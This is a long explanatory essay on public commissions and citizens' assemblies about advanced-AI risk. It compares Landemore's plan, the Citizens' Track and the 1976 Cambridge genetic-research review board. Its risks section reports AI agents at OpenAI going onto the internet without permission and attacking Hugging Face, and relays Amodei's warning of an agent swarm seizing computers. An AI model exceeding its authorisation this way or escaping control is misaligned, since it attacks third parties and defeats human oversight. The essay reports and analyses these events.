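# Public commissions on advanced AI risk, from city to world: proposals, design and obstacles

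## What a public commission on AI risk is, and why people want one

A public commission is a temporary or permanent body that takes evidence on a question of public concern and reports publicly, but does not make or enforce rules. Governments have long used such bodies for subjects that are both technical and contested, such as nuclear power and genetic engineering. A growing number of people now propose them for the risks of advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems and the more capable ones developers expect to come next. The proposals range from a panel in one city to a deliberation among citizens of every country.

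### The risks at issue

The most familiar danger is misuse, in which someone uses an AI system to do harm. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are the usual examples, because both have long required expertise that few people have, and a capable model can supply some of it. Specialists disagree about how much a model adds to what a determined attacker could already do, and how much the same model helps defenders.

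Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) inside OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, went onto the internet without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who heads the rival developer Anthropic, then called on the industry to slow down. He warned that a more capable version of the same swarm of agents might seize computers across the internet within six to twelve months, though this timetable is one executive's forecast.

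Concentration of power is a worry even if AI systems work as intended, because whoever controls them might gain a lasting advantage over everyone else. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) identified a handful of organisations that shape the technology, among them OpenAI with its backer Microsoft, Google DeepMind, and the Chinese state acting through companies such as Baidu and Tencent. Countries without a leading developer fear depending on those that have one.

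### Four kinds of body

People who call for "a commission" on these risks often have quite different bodies in mind.

| Body | Who sits | What it produces | What force that has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert commission | Appointees with relevant knowledge, office or standing | Findings and recommendations | Advisory |
| Citizens' assembly | Ordinary people, drawn by lottery, who hear evidence and discuss it | Recommendations | Advisory, unless a government has promised to answer or act |
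| Scientific panel | Researchers | An assessment of the state of knowledge, without policy advice | None directly; governments and negotiators may rely on it |
| Regulator | Officials with powers under a statute | Rules, orders, penalties, sometimes licences | Binding |

In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026), Zoë Baird, a former senior counselor at the US Commerce Department, proposes an expert commission made up of congressional committee leaders, former officials, independent specialists, and representatives of the public interest and of business, including AI developers. It would make an initial report within six months, and Congress would be free to act on the report or ignore it. Patel and Wilson describe a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly, which its organisers launched in New York in September 2024 with backing from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. It was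 to take up climate first and AI from early 2026. The best-known scientific panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors assess research on warming and leave the choice of policy to governments.

The name "commission" covers both regulators and bodies with no powers. *The AI Regulatory Commission*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026), proposes a new American agency, probably with five members, that could write rules, demand reports from AI companies, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Sunstein leaves open whether it should also license developers. This agency would be a regulator, most like the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce, by contrast, has no powers. Two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute, host it, and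 a former commerce secretary and a former Speaker of the House chair it. Its members are to draft policy playbooks about jobs over a year. It addresses policymakers in general, so no particular office has to respond.

Some official groups fit none of the four descriptions. In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a federal task force on AI. According to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026), the other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The group is to consult consumers, religious organisations and companies, much as a commission would, but its members are serving officials who report to the president and his chief of staff.

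### The argument for a commission

Advocates seldom set their case out in full. It seems to run as follows:

1. Decisions about advanced AI affect nearly everyone.
2. A few firms and governments now make those decisions.
3. Some of the decisions turn on values as well as on facts.
4. Neither firms nor experts have the standing to settle a question of values for everyone else.
5. Therefore a public body, open to people outside the industry and the research community, should examine these decisions before anyone makes them.

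Few people dispute that AI has wide effects. After the attack on Hugging Face, an expert told CBS News that events inside the leading AI companies now clearly affect everyone outside them (*The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*).

A voluntary accord signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 illustrates who makes decisions about AI risk. The seven signatories were Trump, the only elected official among them, and senior figures from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of each board to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The companies had already adopted or promised some of these measures,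 and critics objected that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger.

Suppose researchers agreed that a planned system carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe and a good chance of curing several major diseases. Whether to build it would still be a question of values, because it depends on how much risk people will accept for how much benefit, and on whether those who bear the risk are the ones who benefit. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore makes this point about a statement signed in July 2026 by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates. The statement called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI for the good of society, but Landemore observes that it treats society only as a beneficiary and never as a participant.

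The conclusion is weaker than advocates tend to assume. If experts cannot settle questions of value for everyone else, neither can a commission of experts. Such a commission is worth having because it can establish facts, lay out options and expose disagreement, but this does not justify letting it decide how much risk the public should run. A citizens' assembly has a better claim to decide that question, though it depends on witnesses for the technical facts. The premises are also compatible with the much older view that an elected legislature should decide.

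### A ban with two conditions

The need for such a body is clearest in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, although the statement does not mention one. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the statement on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, roughly AI that far surpasses human beings at thinking, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that day. More than 71,000 people have signed it, from across the political spectrum. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

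They ask for the prohibition to last until there is both a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build such systems safely and keep them controllable, and "strong public buy-in."

No existing body could certify either. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI, but its task is to summarise evidence, and nobody has authorised it to declare a technology safe. To certify a consensus, someone would have to decide which scientists count and how many dissenters a "broad" consensus allows. They would also have to decide what the ban covers, and the institute's own wording on this varies. The preamble to the Statement describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), refers to "most" cognitive tasks, which is a much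 lower bar.

Public buy-in is harder still. Hardin cites a national US poll in which 64% held that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% favoured robust regulation and 5% supported the present, unregulated course. These figures do not support the conclusion of Max Tegmark, the institute's president, that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, because people who decline to endorse unregulated development may be undecided or may accept a regulated race. A poll of Americans also leaves out most of the people the decision would affect, and it records what respondents think before they have heard the evidence or each other's views.

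The sharpest criticism came from the policy analyst Dean Ball. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, recorded Ball's exchange with the signatories at the time in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball argued that a detailed version of the ban would be far less appealing to sign, because stopping everyone everywhere would take a global organisation with essentially unchecked power. He also could not see how existing research would continue under a rule of "until proven safe". Tegmark answered that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour was far easier to restrict. Others pointed out that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without the kind of centralised power Ball feared.

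Tegmark's comparison with the child-labour campaign works for the ban itself, because a movement can leave lawmakers to define what they prohibit. It doesn't work for the Statement's conditions for lifting the ban, because the child-labour campaign had nothing comparable. Those conditions mean little until some body can judge whether the world has met them. One of Mowshowitz's readers complained that no technology from fire to the mobile phone had ever won public buy-in, so the ban would last more or less forever. Nobody can refute that complaint without an agreed way to measure buy-in.

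### The case against

Opponents of new commissions can argue that democracies already have a body that represents the public, the legislature. Voters choose its members and can remove them, and it can summon witnesses and pass binding laws. Members of a citizens' assembly face no election, and commissioners owe their seats to whoever appointed them. On this view, the remedy for weak AI law is to press the legislature to do its job, and a separate body only makes it less clear who is responsible.

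This is a serious objection to any body that would take decisions away from a legislature, but it has less force against one that advises. Baird's commission would include congressional leaders and report to Congress, which would still write the law. She describes Congress as unprepared for the subject. Amodei's doubts extend beyond Congress. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an essay in which he finds it "deeply unclear" whether existing social and political systems are ready for the power that AI will bring. If he is right, that is a reason to help legislatures rather than bypass them.

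The other complaint is that commissions delay action. A government under pressure can appoint a commission, refer every demand to it, and receive the report once attention has moved on. Waiting may be unusually harmful with AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet a neighbour. He notes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. If a commission had sat for two of those years, the systems it studied would probably have been outdated by the time it reported.

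Baird proposes a short deadline, along with some steps that would begin before the report is finished, such as independent reviewers inside the companies and a government safety review. She cites a Markle Foundation task force that took six months in 2002 to draw up a plan for sharing intelligence about terrorism. She writes that agencies began to carry it out well before the official 9/11 Commission had finished. Baird is a former chief executive of the foundation, so this is an insider's account, and a private task force could skip the appointments and negotiations that slow a public one. The example shows that a quick advisory report can be useful, but not that a commission with members from both parties and from industry could agree on one as quickly.

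### One decision at three levels

A legislature answers to the voters of one country, a constituency that is too wide for some parts of an AI decision and too narrow for others. Many proposals therefore have several tiers, usually local, national and global. (Landemore's plan also has three tiers, but hers are stages of increasing depth.) One case that shows how the levels divide is the decision whether to let a company carry out a very large training run, in which thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months to produce a new model.

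A town where a data centre is proposed has to consider land, noise, water and the load on the electricity grid. NPR describes grassroots opposition to data centres from supporters of both American parties, and Trump said that executives had agreed to respond with money for local schools or steps to lower energy costs. A local panel can judge whether such an offer is fair, but it can't judge the model, because planners often approve a building without knowing what its owner will train there. A dangerous model would also put people in other counties at just as much risk.

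Whether the run is safe enough to go ahead is a matter for national law. A government can require tests before or during training, inspect the developer's security and impose penalties. The United States has only part of this system. Baird points out that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation can evaluate AI risks but belongs to an agency that develops voluntary standards and does not regulate. The agency Sunstein proposes would fill that gap, and if Congress gave it licensing powers, the developer would need its permission for the run.

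A model approved in one country can still harm people in others, who had no say in the approval, if it escapes control or criminals steal it. Their governments may want common limits, notice of the largest training runs or a way to report accidents. The UN Security Council took up global safeguards in September 2026. That month the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, though Trump said afterwards that he had not wanted to do anything because America was ahead.

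The levels also interfere with one another. Trump warned that if local opposition continued, data centres would be "forced to go overseas or other locations". A town that refuses may therefore only move the run, perhaps to a country with weaker safety law, leaving the global risk the same or higher. Strict national law can have the same effect. An international agreement to allow the run, meanwhile, would give no town a reason to accept the power lines. Even if each level answers its own part of the question competently, the answers can conflict. For example, the town and the national regulator might both approve a run that neighbouring countries consider reckless.

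## The main proposals for layered deliberation, compared

Three published sets of designs offer a starting point for fitting local, national and global deliberation together. Hélène Landemore's plan, which appeared in Noema magazine in August 2026, begins with a fast consultation run by AI and adds slower human bodies as time allows. A 2024 report from Connected by Data, a British nonprofit that works on public involvement in decisions about data and AI, sets out five separate options. The same organisation helped write a July 2026 white paper for a Citizens' Track, which would attach public deliberation to meetings at the United Nations.

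### Landemore's plan: a quick draft, then slower bodies

If there were several years to do it, Landemore would choose in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, ending in a global citizens' assembly. She doubts there is that much time, so she proposes starting with a faster process.

AI companies would run the opening consultation through their own chatbots, because these reach so many people. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Google and Meta report roughly as many for their assistants. The companies would ask users what they want AI to do for them, what it should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. Within months, AI models would turn the answers into a short draft of what a large part of the world's population wants from AI and refuses to accept. The draft could report regions separately where they differ. Landemore expects, for instance,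 more concern with individual privacy in the West and more with development and control over national data in Africa and India.

She would rather have models from several companies work on the draft together than rely on one company's model. Any disagreements between the models would leave a record of positions taken and abandoned, which outsiders could check. She concedes that a few laboratories would still control all the models and that none of the models summarises neutrally.

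The next stage is live online deliberation, facilitated by AI systems. In the consultation, each person talks only to a machine and never has to answer objections from people with different interests. The live groups would let people hear one another's reasons and reject recommendations they found unconvincing after discussion. Landemore's model is a 2022 Meta forum in which nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed harassment in the company's virtual-reality worlds. She does not say how organisers would choose participants for the new deliberation.

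Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies would meet in every country and region, with referendums where possible. Their results would go to a concluding global assembly, which could ratify the existing text, amend it or replace it. These assemblies would include people who don't use chatbots and would have the official standing that a company's consultation lacks.

In Landemore's proposal, the convener changes during the process. Landemore asks the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta by name to start it. Governments would give the assemblies public money, official status and a promise to act on the results. The UN would convene the final global assembly and make sure that the companies did not end up owning the process they had started.

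Landemore compares the force of the finished text to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but over decades governments and campaigners would invoke it, and those who flouted it would damage their reputations. She adds that anyone who refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and favourable arrangements for chips and computing power.

The comparison makes the plan look somewhat stronger than it is. The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration in December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions, so most governments at the time had at least endorsed it. Even so, the two treaties that turned much of it into legal obligations came into force only in 1976. A draft compiled from chatbot conversations would start without any government's vote. The Declaration also carried no threat of exclusion. Cutting off a country's chips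 would require a separate agreement among the states and firms that control the supply, and the plan's force would come mostly from that agreement. Landemore does not explain how to secure it.

### What changed since 2023

The plan has a precursor in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023), published in Fortune. Andrew Sorota was then a researcher at the philanthropic initiative Schmidt Futures, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's digital minister. The three wanted the UN to commission the process. A global assembly would agree on the boundaries of AI and write a universal bill of rights, and local assemblies would then work out policies for their own legal and political settings. Separate groups, including AI leaders and specialists in participation, would design and run the deliberations. Former members of citizens' assemblies would sit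 on the governing body, balanced between the global North and South.

By 2026 Landemore was proposing that the companies, rather than the UN, convene the process first, because she thinks governments are too slow and none of them could or would take this on alone. She had also reversed the order of the assemblies, without giving a reason. In the 2023 version, the global assembly set principles for the local ones to apply, whereas in the new plan the local assemblies deliberate first and send their results to the global one.

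The reversal matters to anyone setting up a local body. In the 2023 design, a local assembly made its own decision, whereas in the newer one it supplies material for somebody else's. The 2023 design would better serve residents weighing a data centre, since a global assembly won't set local noise limits.

*Fostering More Inclusive Democracy with AI* (Landemore, December 2023) makes the case for putting AI into the process and looks back at two very large consultations. About 1.5 million people took part in France's Great National Debate of 2019, which President Macron launched in response to the yellow vest protests. The European Union's Conference on the Future of Europe drew 5 million visitors to its website and 700,000 people into its debates. Landemore wrote that politicians easily ignored what people told them in such exercises because they were overwhelmed by the raw material or unsure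 what it meant. Six months earlier, she and her co-writers had called the European conference a good precedent.

AI can help with a backlog of unread submissions, but the backlog may not have been the main problem. A minister who dislikes the public's recommendations can ignore a clear summary as easily as a muddled one, unless the minister is required to reply.

### Five options from 2024

Landemore proposes one sequence, while Connected by Data's *Options for a Global Citizens Assembly on AI* (September 2024) offers alternatives that a convener could adopt separately. Experience with most of them already existed then or has grown since.

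The most modest proposal is a citizens' review of summits and scientific reports, in which members of the public follow the work of diplomats and experts and publish their own judgement of it. Connected by Data tried this in 2023 with its People's Panel on AI. According to Davies's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, members with no particular experience of AI governance spent four days following the British government's AI Safety Summit. They watched the webcasts, went to fringe events, questioned experts who had attended the summit, and then wrote recommendations. A review like this needs few people and little time. But the summit's hosts have already chosen the subject, so a panel that spends its four days on their agenda has little chance to ask what they left out.

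An independent global assembly would choose its own question. The nearest precedent is the Global Citizens' Assembly's work on climate and food, in which 100 people chosen by lottery each spent more than 40 hours learning about the subject. It was not wholly independent, because its organisers developed it with the Brazilian government, host of the COP30 climate summit. An independent assembly is freer to ask awkward questions, but governments have no obligation to answer them, so involving Brazil may have been wise.

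In a distributed dialogue, many groups hold their own meetings using the same questions and materials, then send in the results. Davies reports that the UK's education department commissioned one in 2025 on generative AI in schools. Teachers used a toolkit to run discussions in their classrooms, and within six weeks the organisers had collected the views of more than 1,000 students. The students stressed that AI should not displace their relationships with teachers. The department changed its standards for AI in schools as a result.

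This is the best evidence of uptake for any of the designs, though it comes from an organisation describing its own project. The uptake probably owes more to the client than to the format, because the department had asked the question and could change the standards itself. If a thousand students had sent the same views to a UN meeting, they would not have reached anyone with that power.

Digital dialogue at scale uses software to gather and sort the views of very many people. On Pol.is, a platform widely used in Taiwan, people write short opinions and vote on those of others, and the software maps who agrees with whom. Landemore puts its use there at 12 million people, nearly half the population. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users of its Claude model, in 159 countries and 70 languages, in a single week. The exercise shows how quickly a company can collect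 answers, but it consisted of interviews, and the participants never met one another. Landemore's opening consultation is essentially digital dialogue on a far larger scale.

The remaining option is a commissioning body, a standing office that would order deliberations when other institutions needed them, rather than deliberate itself. It would spare each convener from having to devise a method and find facilitators from scratch. It would also need a steady budget and, harder to secure, institutions that want to hear from the public often enough to keep it busy.

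### The Citizens' Track

The Citizens' Track combines several of these options and gives them a fixed destination. It began with an online workshop in March 2026, which more than 50 people attended. The hosts were the democracy section of the Swiss foreign ministry, Connected by Data and the Iswe Foundation, which promotes citizens' assemblies. They copied a citizens' track on climate, which started at COP30 the year before and follows the annual cycle of the UN climate talks, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026).

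The white paper followed on 6 July, when the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and other interested parties, opened in Geneva. University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) lists three requirements for the design: engagement from global institutions at the top, community assemblies at the bottom, and "docking points" to connect them. A docking point is a set place in an official process where officials receive the conclusions of public deliberations and have to consider them. It might be a chance to shape the agenda beforehand or a slot in the main session.

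Davies's submission to the UN sets out the requests in stages:

1. At the 2026 Dialogue, the UN would exhibit the results of earlier public deliberations, let people from them speak, and set up video links so that citizens meeting elsewhere could question the experts in Geneva.
2. Before the 2027 Dialogue, it would name the questions that most need public discussion and invite assemblies around the world to take them up and report back.
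3. At later Dialogues, a transnational civic assembly would have a regular place beside the UN's scientific panel. Someone would track what became of the public's contributions and tell the participants.

The white paper calls for governments and other leaders in AI governance to give political support and commit to creating the docking points, according to Davies's summary, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*. The submission would also give affected communities a role in checking whether commitments have been kept. Funders would pay for local assemblies and the institutions that link them to global meetings. Organisers would share evidence and teaching materials so that a group in one country would not have to start from nothing.

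The organisers obtained much less than a docking point in Geneva. They launched the paper at an official breakfast side event, and two days later held a workshop at the UN's Geneva headquarters on how to deliver it. *Citizens’ Track on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) describes the workshop as a meeting of practitioners, funders and advocates. At the end of July the project had no dedicated budget for its next steps. Connected by Data's *tim weeknotes* (2026) describes plans for a small delivery unit and a goal of hundreds of community assemblies before the next Dialogue in mid-2027.

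Those assemblies need not all be of one kind. Davies (2026), in *Trialing a Community Conversation on AI for the Citizens' Track*, distinguishes three formats:

| Format | Length | Size | How people come to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community conversation | 1.5 to 3 hours | Whoever attends | Open invitation |
| Community assembly | 4 to 16 hours, over one or two days | 15 to 50 | Organisers invite a diverse group |
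| Citizens' assembly | 30 to 40 hours, over four to six days | 30 to 100 | Lottery, adjusted to match the population |

Davies tried out the shortest format on 1 September 2026 with a Women's Institute, a local women's club, in the English village of Randwick. Around 30 women aged between 40 and 80 met for an hour, less than the minimum in the table. They chose pictures that matched their feelings about AI, saw a demonstration, and talked in small groups about the near future of areas such as work and education. There was no time for the planned vote on the most important messages to decision-makers. Of the 31 people present, 15 handed in a card.

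Davies acknowledges that he influenced the village discussions without meaning to, despite his experience as a facilitator. He had asked the groups to imagine gradual progress, and some women felt that he was nudging them to engage with AI when they might have preferred to reject it. One told him afterwards that his talk had been too positive. Organisers of several hundred meetings will need to test their materials on both sceptics and enthusiasts before sending them out, because otherwise the same bias will appear in every meeting and look like agreement.

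The organisers' other evidence is a case book of more than 80 public processes on AI over five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries. It leaves little doubt that people will take part when asked. However, some participants in the March workshop were sceptical of the UN, citing reports that critical speeches at its AI for Good summit had been censored. They also worried that forums open to all "stakeholders" mostly empower those with money and specialist knowledge. If they are right, a docking point could make such a forum appear to have public consent without changing what it does.

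### Speed, conveners and the duty to answer

The designs differ most in who starts them and how soon they produce anything. Any times the table gives for the five options come from the precedents above.

| Design | Time to a first result | Convener | Who takes part | How the levels connect | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landemore's plan | Months for the draft, years for the assemblies | AI companies, then governments and the UN | Chatbot users, then online groups, then people chosen by lot | Each stage can revise the text before it | Nobody, though refusal may be costly |
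| Review of summits and reports | Days | Any competent organiser | A small panel of the public | Follows an existing process | Nobody, unless the summit's hosts agree to |
| Independent global assembly | Months | Its own organisers | About 100 people chosen by lot | A single global body | Nobody, unless a government agrees to |
| Distributed dialogue | Weeks | Local hosts with shared materials | Whoever the hosts bring in | Common questions, pooled results | The office that asked, if there is one |
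| Digital dialogue at scale | A week or more | Whoever runs the platform | Whoever logs on or accepts an invitation | Software sorts the answers | Whoever posed the question, if they promised to |
| Commissioning body | Depends on the order | The body itself | Depends on the order | One office serves many institutions | The institution that places the order |
| Citizens' Track | The next Dialogue, in 2027 | A delivery unit and local groups | Open, invited or chosen by lot, by format | Docking points | The UN Dialogue, if it accepts the role |

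The proposals also differ in what their tiers represent. In the 2023 call, the tiers are geographic: the world, and then particular countries or localities. Landemore's 2026 tiers are stages that differ in depth. Her opening draft may report regions separately, but only the last tier has assemblies that belong to a particular country or locality. The Citizens' Track varies both place and depth, so a village or a country can hold either a two-hour conversation or a six-day assembly.

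This affects whether one tier may overrule another. When tiers are stages of depth, the deeper one should prevail because its members have considered the same question for longer. That reasoning doesn't apply to tiers that represent different places. Deliberating longer than a town's assembly doesn't give a global assembly the right to decide where the town's power lines go. Landemore's concluding assembly can supersede the earlier texts, but the plan doesn't specify whether those include the conclusions of a national assembly that disagrees. The Citizens' Track has at least a principle for such cases. Under Davies's submission, affected communities would take each decision at the lowest level that can handle it, subject to human rights. The submission doesn't specify who decides which level that is.

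The last column of the table is the weakest for every design. *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (2024), a framework prompted by experiments such as those at Meta and Anthropic, helps explain why. It grades how far the decisions in a given domain result from a democratic process, so a large consultation counts for little if the company still makes the decision. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *why most efforts towards democratic ai fall short*, argues that OpenAI's experiments in public input stayed disconnected from its decisions about what to release. Landemore, who advised the OpenAI programme, agrees that it never came close to what the company's reach could support. The programme funded ten teams out of nearly 1,000 applicants.

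Landemore's remedy is to ask the same companies to do it again on a much larger scale. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, agrees that a few people are deciding for everyone else, but thinks that turning to the AI companies falls far short of a solution. Landemore can reply that nobody else could do it this year, which is probably true of the consultation. A convener trying to inform one real decision has less need for a billion users, and would do better to copy the education department by finding the office responsible for the decision, having it ask the question, and running the meetings within weeks.

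### Can a flawed first draft be corrected later?

Landemore knows that her opening consultation would leave out a great many people. She thinks that it should go ahead anyway, and her argument can be set out as follows:

1. A text based on a large but unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy.
2. Every constitutional tradition that people now accept as legitimate began with an exclusion at least as serious. Most early democratic constitutions, for example, were written by men, for men.
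3. Later generations did not void those constitutions. They built on them and corrected the exclusion.
4. Therefore an early text on AI can be worth having despite whom it leaves out, because slower and more inclusive bodies can correct it.

The examples in premise 2 are a biased sample, because the traditions that people now accept as legitimate are mostly ones that somebody corrected. If they had permanently excluded women or racial minorities, few people would accept them today. The premises therefore show that correction is possible, but they give very little evidence of how often it happens. The sample leaves out South Africa, whose constitutions excluded the black majority for most of the twentieth century. The country replaced them in the 1990s instead of building on them.

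Even the successful corrections were slow. The United States ratified its constitution in 1788 but did not guarantee women the vote until 1920. In Switzerland, where male voters had to approve women's suffrage, two-thirds of those voting rejected it in 1959, and a majority accepted it only in 1971. Landemore wants to start with chatbots because there may be very little time. If so, a correction that takes generations would come too late.

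Landemore answers that if time turns out to be short, the world will have an imperfect text instead of none, and if it turns out to be long, the slower stages will take over. But the second half of this answer assumes that those stages will happen. In both countries, the text was corrected because there was a recognised procedure for changing it, and the people it excluded could organise, march and embarrass those in power until someone used that procedure. Landemore's concluding assembly would have the authority to amend the draft, but her plan includes no one with both the means and the motive to make sure that the assembly meets. Companies that find the first draft acceptable have little reason to pay for a body that might tighten it. People without internet access, whom the consultation would miss, may never learn that there was a draft.

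A first draft can also become difficult to change even if no one defends it. Regulators may quote it because it is the only text available. Firms may train models on it and advertise the result as humanity's choice. Participants in the live groups would start from its wording, and striking out a clause that hundreds of millions of people supposedly support takes more confidence than writing a new one.

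The record so far points to a different danger, that the public's input will be neglected. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas its answers were less biased than the standard model's. But in January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, its statement of how the model should behave. A small internal team had written it with help from Claude and a few outside experts. The company had gone back to writing its own principles instead of keeping the public's, and it had never given anyone the right to object.

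Such company texts are the strongest point in Landemore's favour. The political scientist Allison Stanger (2026) argues in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* that a few private firms are already writing the rules of a new constitutional order without citizens. If so, a few people have already written a first draft that shut out everyone else, and consulting several hundred million people would improve on it, provided that the consultation replaced the companies' texts or bound the companies in some way.

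A company's constitution governs its model's behaviour but need not restrain the company. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the California Law Review, gives an example from February 2026, when the US Department of Defense demanded to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Those limits were in the contract, and Anthropic's constitution played no part in the dispute because it does not cover military uses.

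A convener who likes Landemore's sequence could borrow from that example and write the corrections into binding agreements before the consultation opens. The companies could pay for the later assemblies in advance, through a fund they do not control. The draft could lapse on a set date unless an assembly chosen by lot renews it. That assembly could receive rival drafts, or start from a blank page, so that the first wording has less influence. The companies could also commit to answering each of its recommendations publicly by a fixed date. A company that refuses such terms at the start, when it has most to gain from looking open, is unlikely to welcome correction later.

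## Local bodies, and what a city's review of genetic research showed

Cities and regions already have some legal power over advanced AI, though nearly all of it comes from laws about land, purchasing and public safety. A local panel is most useful when it advises an office that holds one of these powers.

| Decision | What a city or region can do | Where its power stops |
|---|---|---|
| Siting of data centres | Refuse permission, or attach conditions on noise, water, electricity and payments to residents | It seldom learns which models the owner will train there |
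| Public procurement | Choose which AI systems its schools and offices buy, and on what terms | Residents and firms can still use the systems it rejects |
| Emergency planning | Prepare for an attack or failure that stops hospitals, water and payments at once | It can limit the damage but cannot prevent the attack |
| Instructions to national representatives | Pass a resolution, or ask legislators to call for an inquiry or a law | The legislators may ignore it |

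A city may be able to do most about catastrophic risk through emergency planning. Its officials can ask whether the water pumps would run without computers even if they disagree about the odds of an AI-assisted attack on the water supply. But a city can't inspect a developer in another state or keep out a model that its residents reach over the internet.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, faced similar limits half a century ago over genetic research at Harvard and MIT. Scientists had already written safety rules for the work, and the city council had to judge whether those rules were good enough for nearby residents.

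### The scientists' rules

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with those of a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Another biologist phoned him to object, partly because the bacteria used in such work live in the human gut. In 1974 Berg and ten colleagues called for a voluntary halt to the experiments that worried them most. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004), Berg recalled that scientists everywhere complied.

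About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA experiments. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reconstructed the four days from tapes and interviews. On the third evening a panel of lawyers described what might happen in court if someone fell ill, and warned that the public would insist on a say. The organisers stayed up that night writing a statement and put it to the participants the next morning, with a deadline of noon. Four or five people voted against it, including one who protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. A day later a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules.

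The rules were meant to match the precautions to the estimated danger. The NIH guidelines that followed in June 1976 set four levels of physical containment for laboratories, from P1, the least strict, to P4. They also covered biological containment, the use of weakened bacteria that would rarely survive outside the laboratory.

During the meeting, Science for the People, an activist group that included molecular biologists, circulated an open letter asking that the halt continue until the public could take part in the decision. Fredrickson found that the conference never formally discussed the letter.

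### Cambridge appoints a board

Harvard's plan to build a P3 laboratory became a public dispute, partly because of an article in a local weekly. The city council held its first hearing on 23 June 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records that at one hearing Mayor Alfred Vellucci told Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", since most people in the room did not know the scientists' abbreviations. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that after a second hearing the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" pause on P3 and P4 work. The council also voted to set up a review board.

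In the letter establishing the board (City of Cambridge, 1976), James Sullivan, the city manager, explained why he had rejected two designs for its membership. One would have mixed supporters and opponents of the research with some neutral citizens, but he expected the partisans to spend their time trying to sway the neutrals. The other would have used only scientists, but the dispute had begun among scientists, so he thought it would be very hard to find a knowledgeable one without a settled view.

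Sullivan chose residents instead, including a structural engineer, a public health nurse, an infectious disease doctor, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, and two former city councillors. One of the councillors, the businessman Daniel Hayes, had also been mayor and was chairing the review board by the time it reported. The review board was not quite a citizens' assembly, because Sullivan picked the members himself rather than drawing lots, and several had medical training or experience of office.

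The board's task was to consider whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. It could hire consultants and ask Harvard and MIT for laboratory plans and for reports from their safety committees. It took evidence through the autumn and finished its report on 21 December 1976.

The board recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra precautions. *DNA, Eventually*, Dalton's report for Harvard's student newspaper, singled out the requirement that P3 experiments use a specially weakened strain of bacteria. The biochemist Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, thought this rule strict enough for P4 work and doubted that any of the other 12 sites with NIH money had one like it. Hayes replied that the rule added caution without much trouble for researchers. The biologist George Wald opposed the research altogether but praised the board for educating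 itself and for its "sober judgement". Meselson was also impressed, but Wald's praise is better evidence of legitimacy because the board had decided against him.

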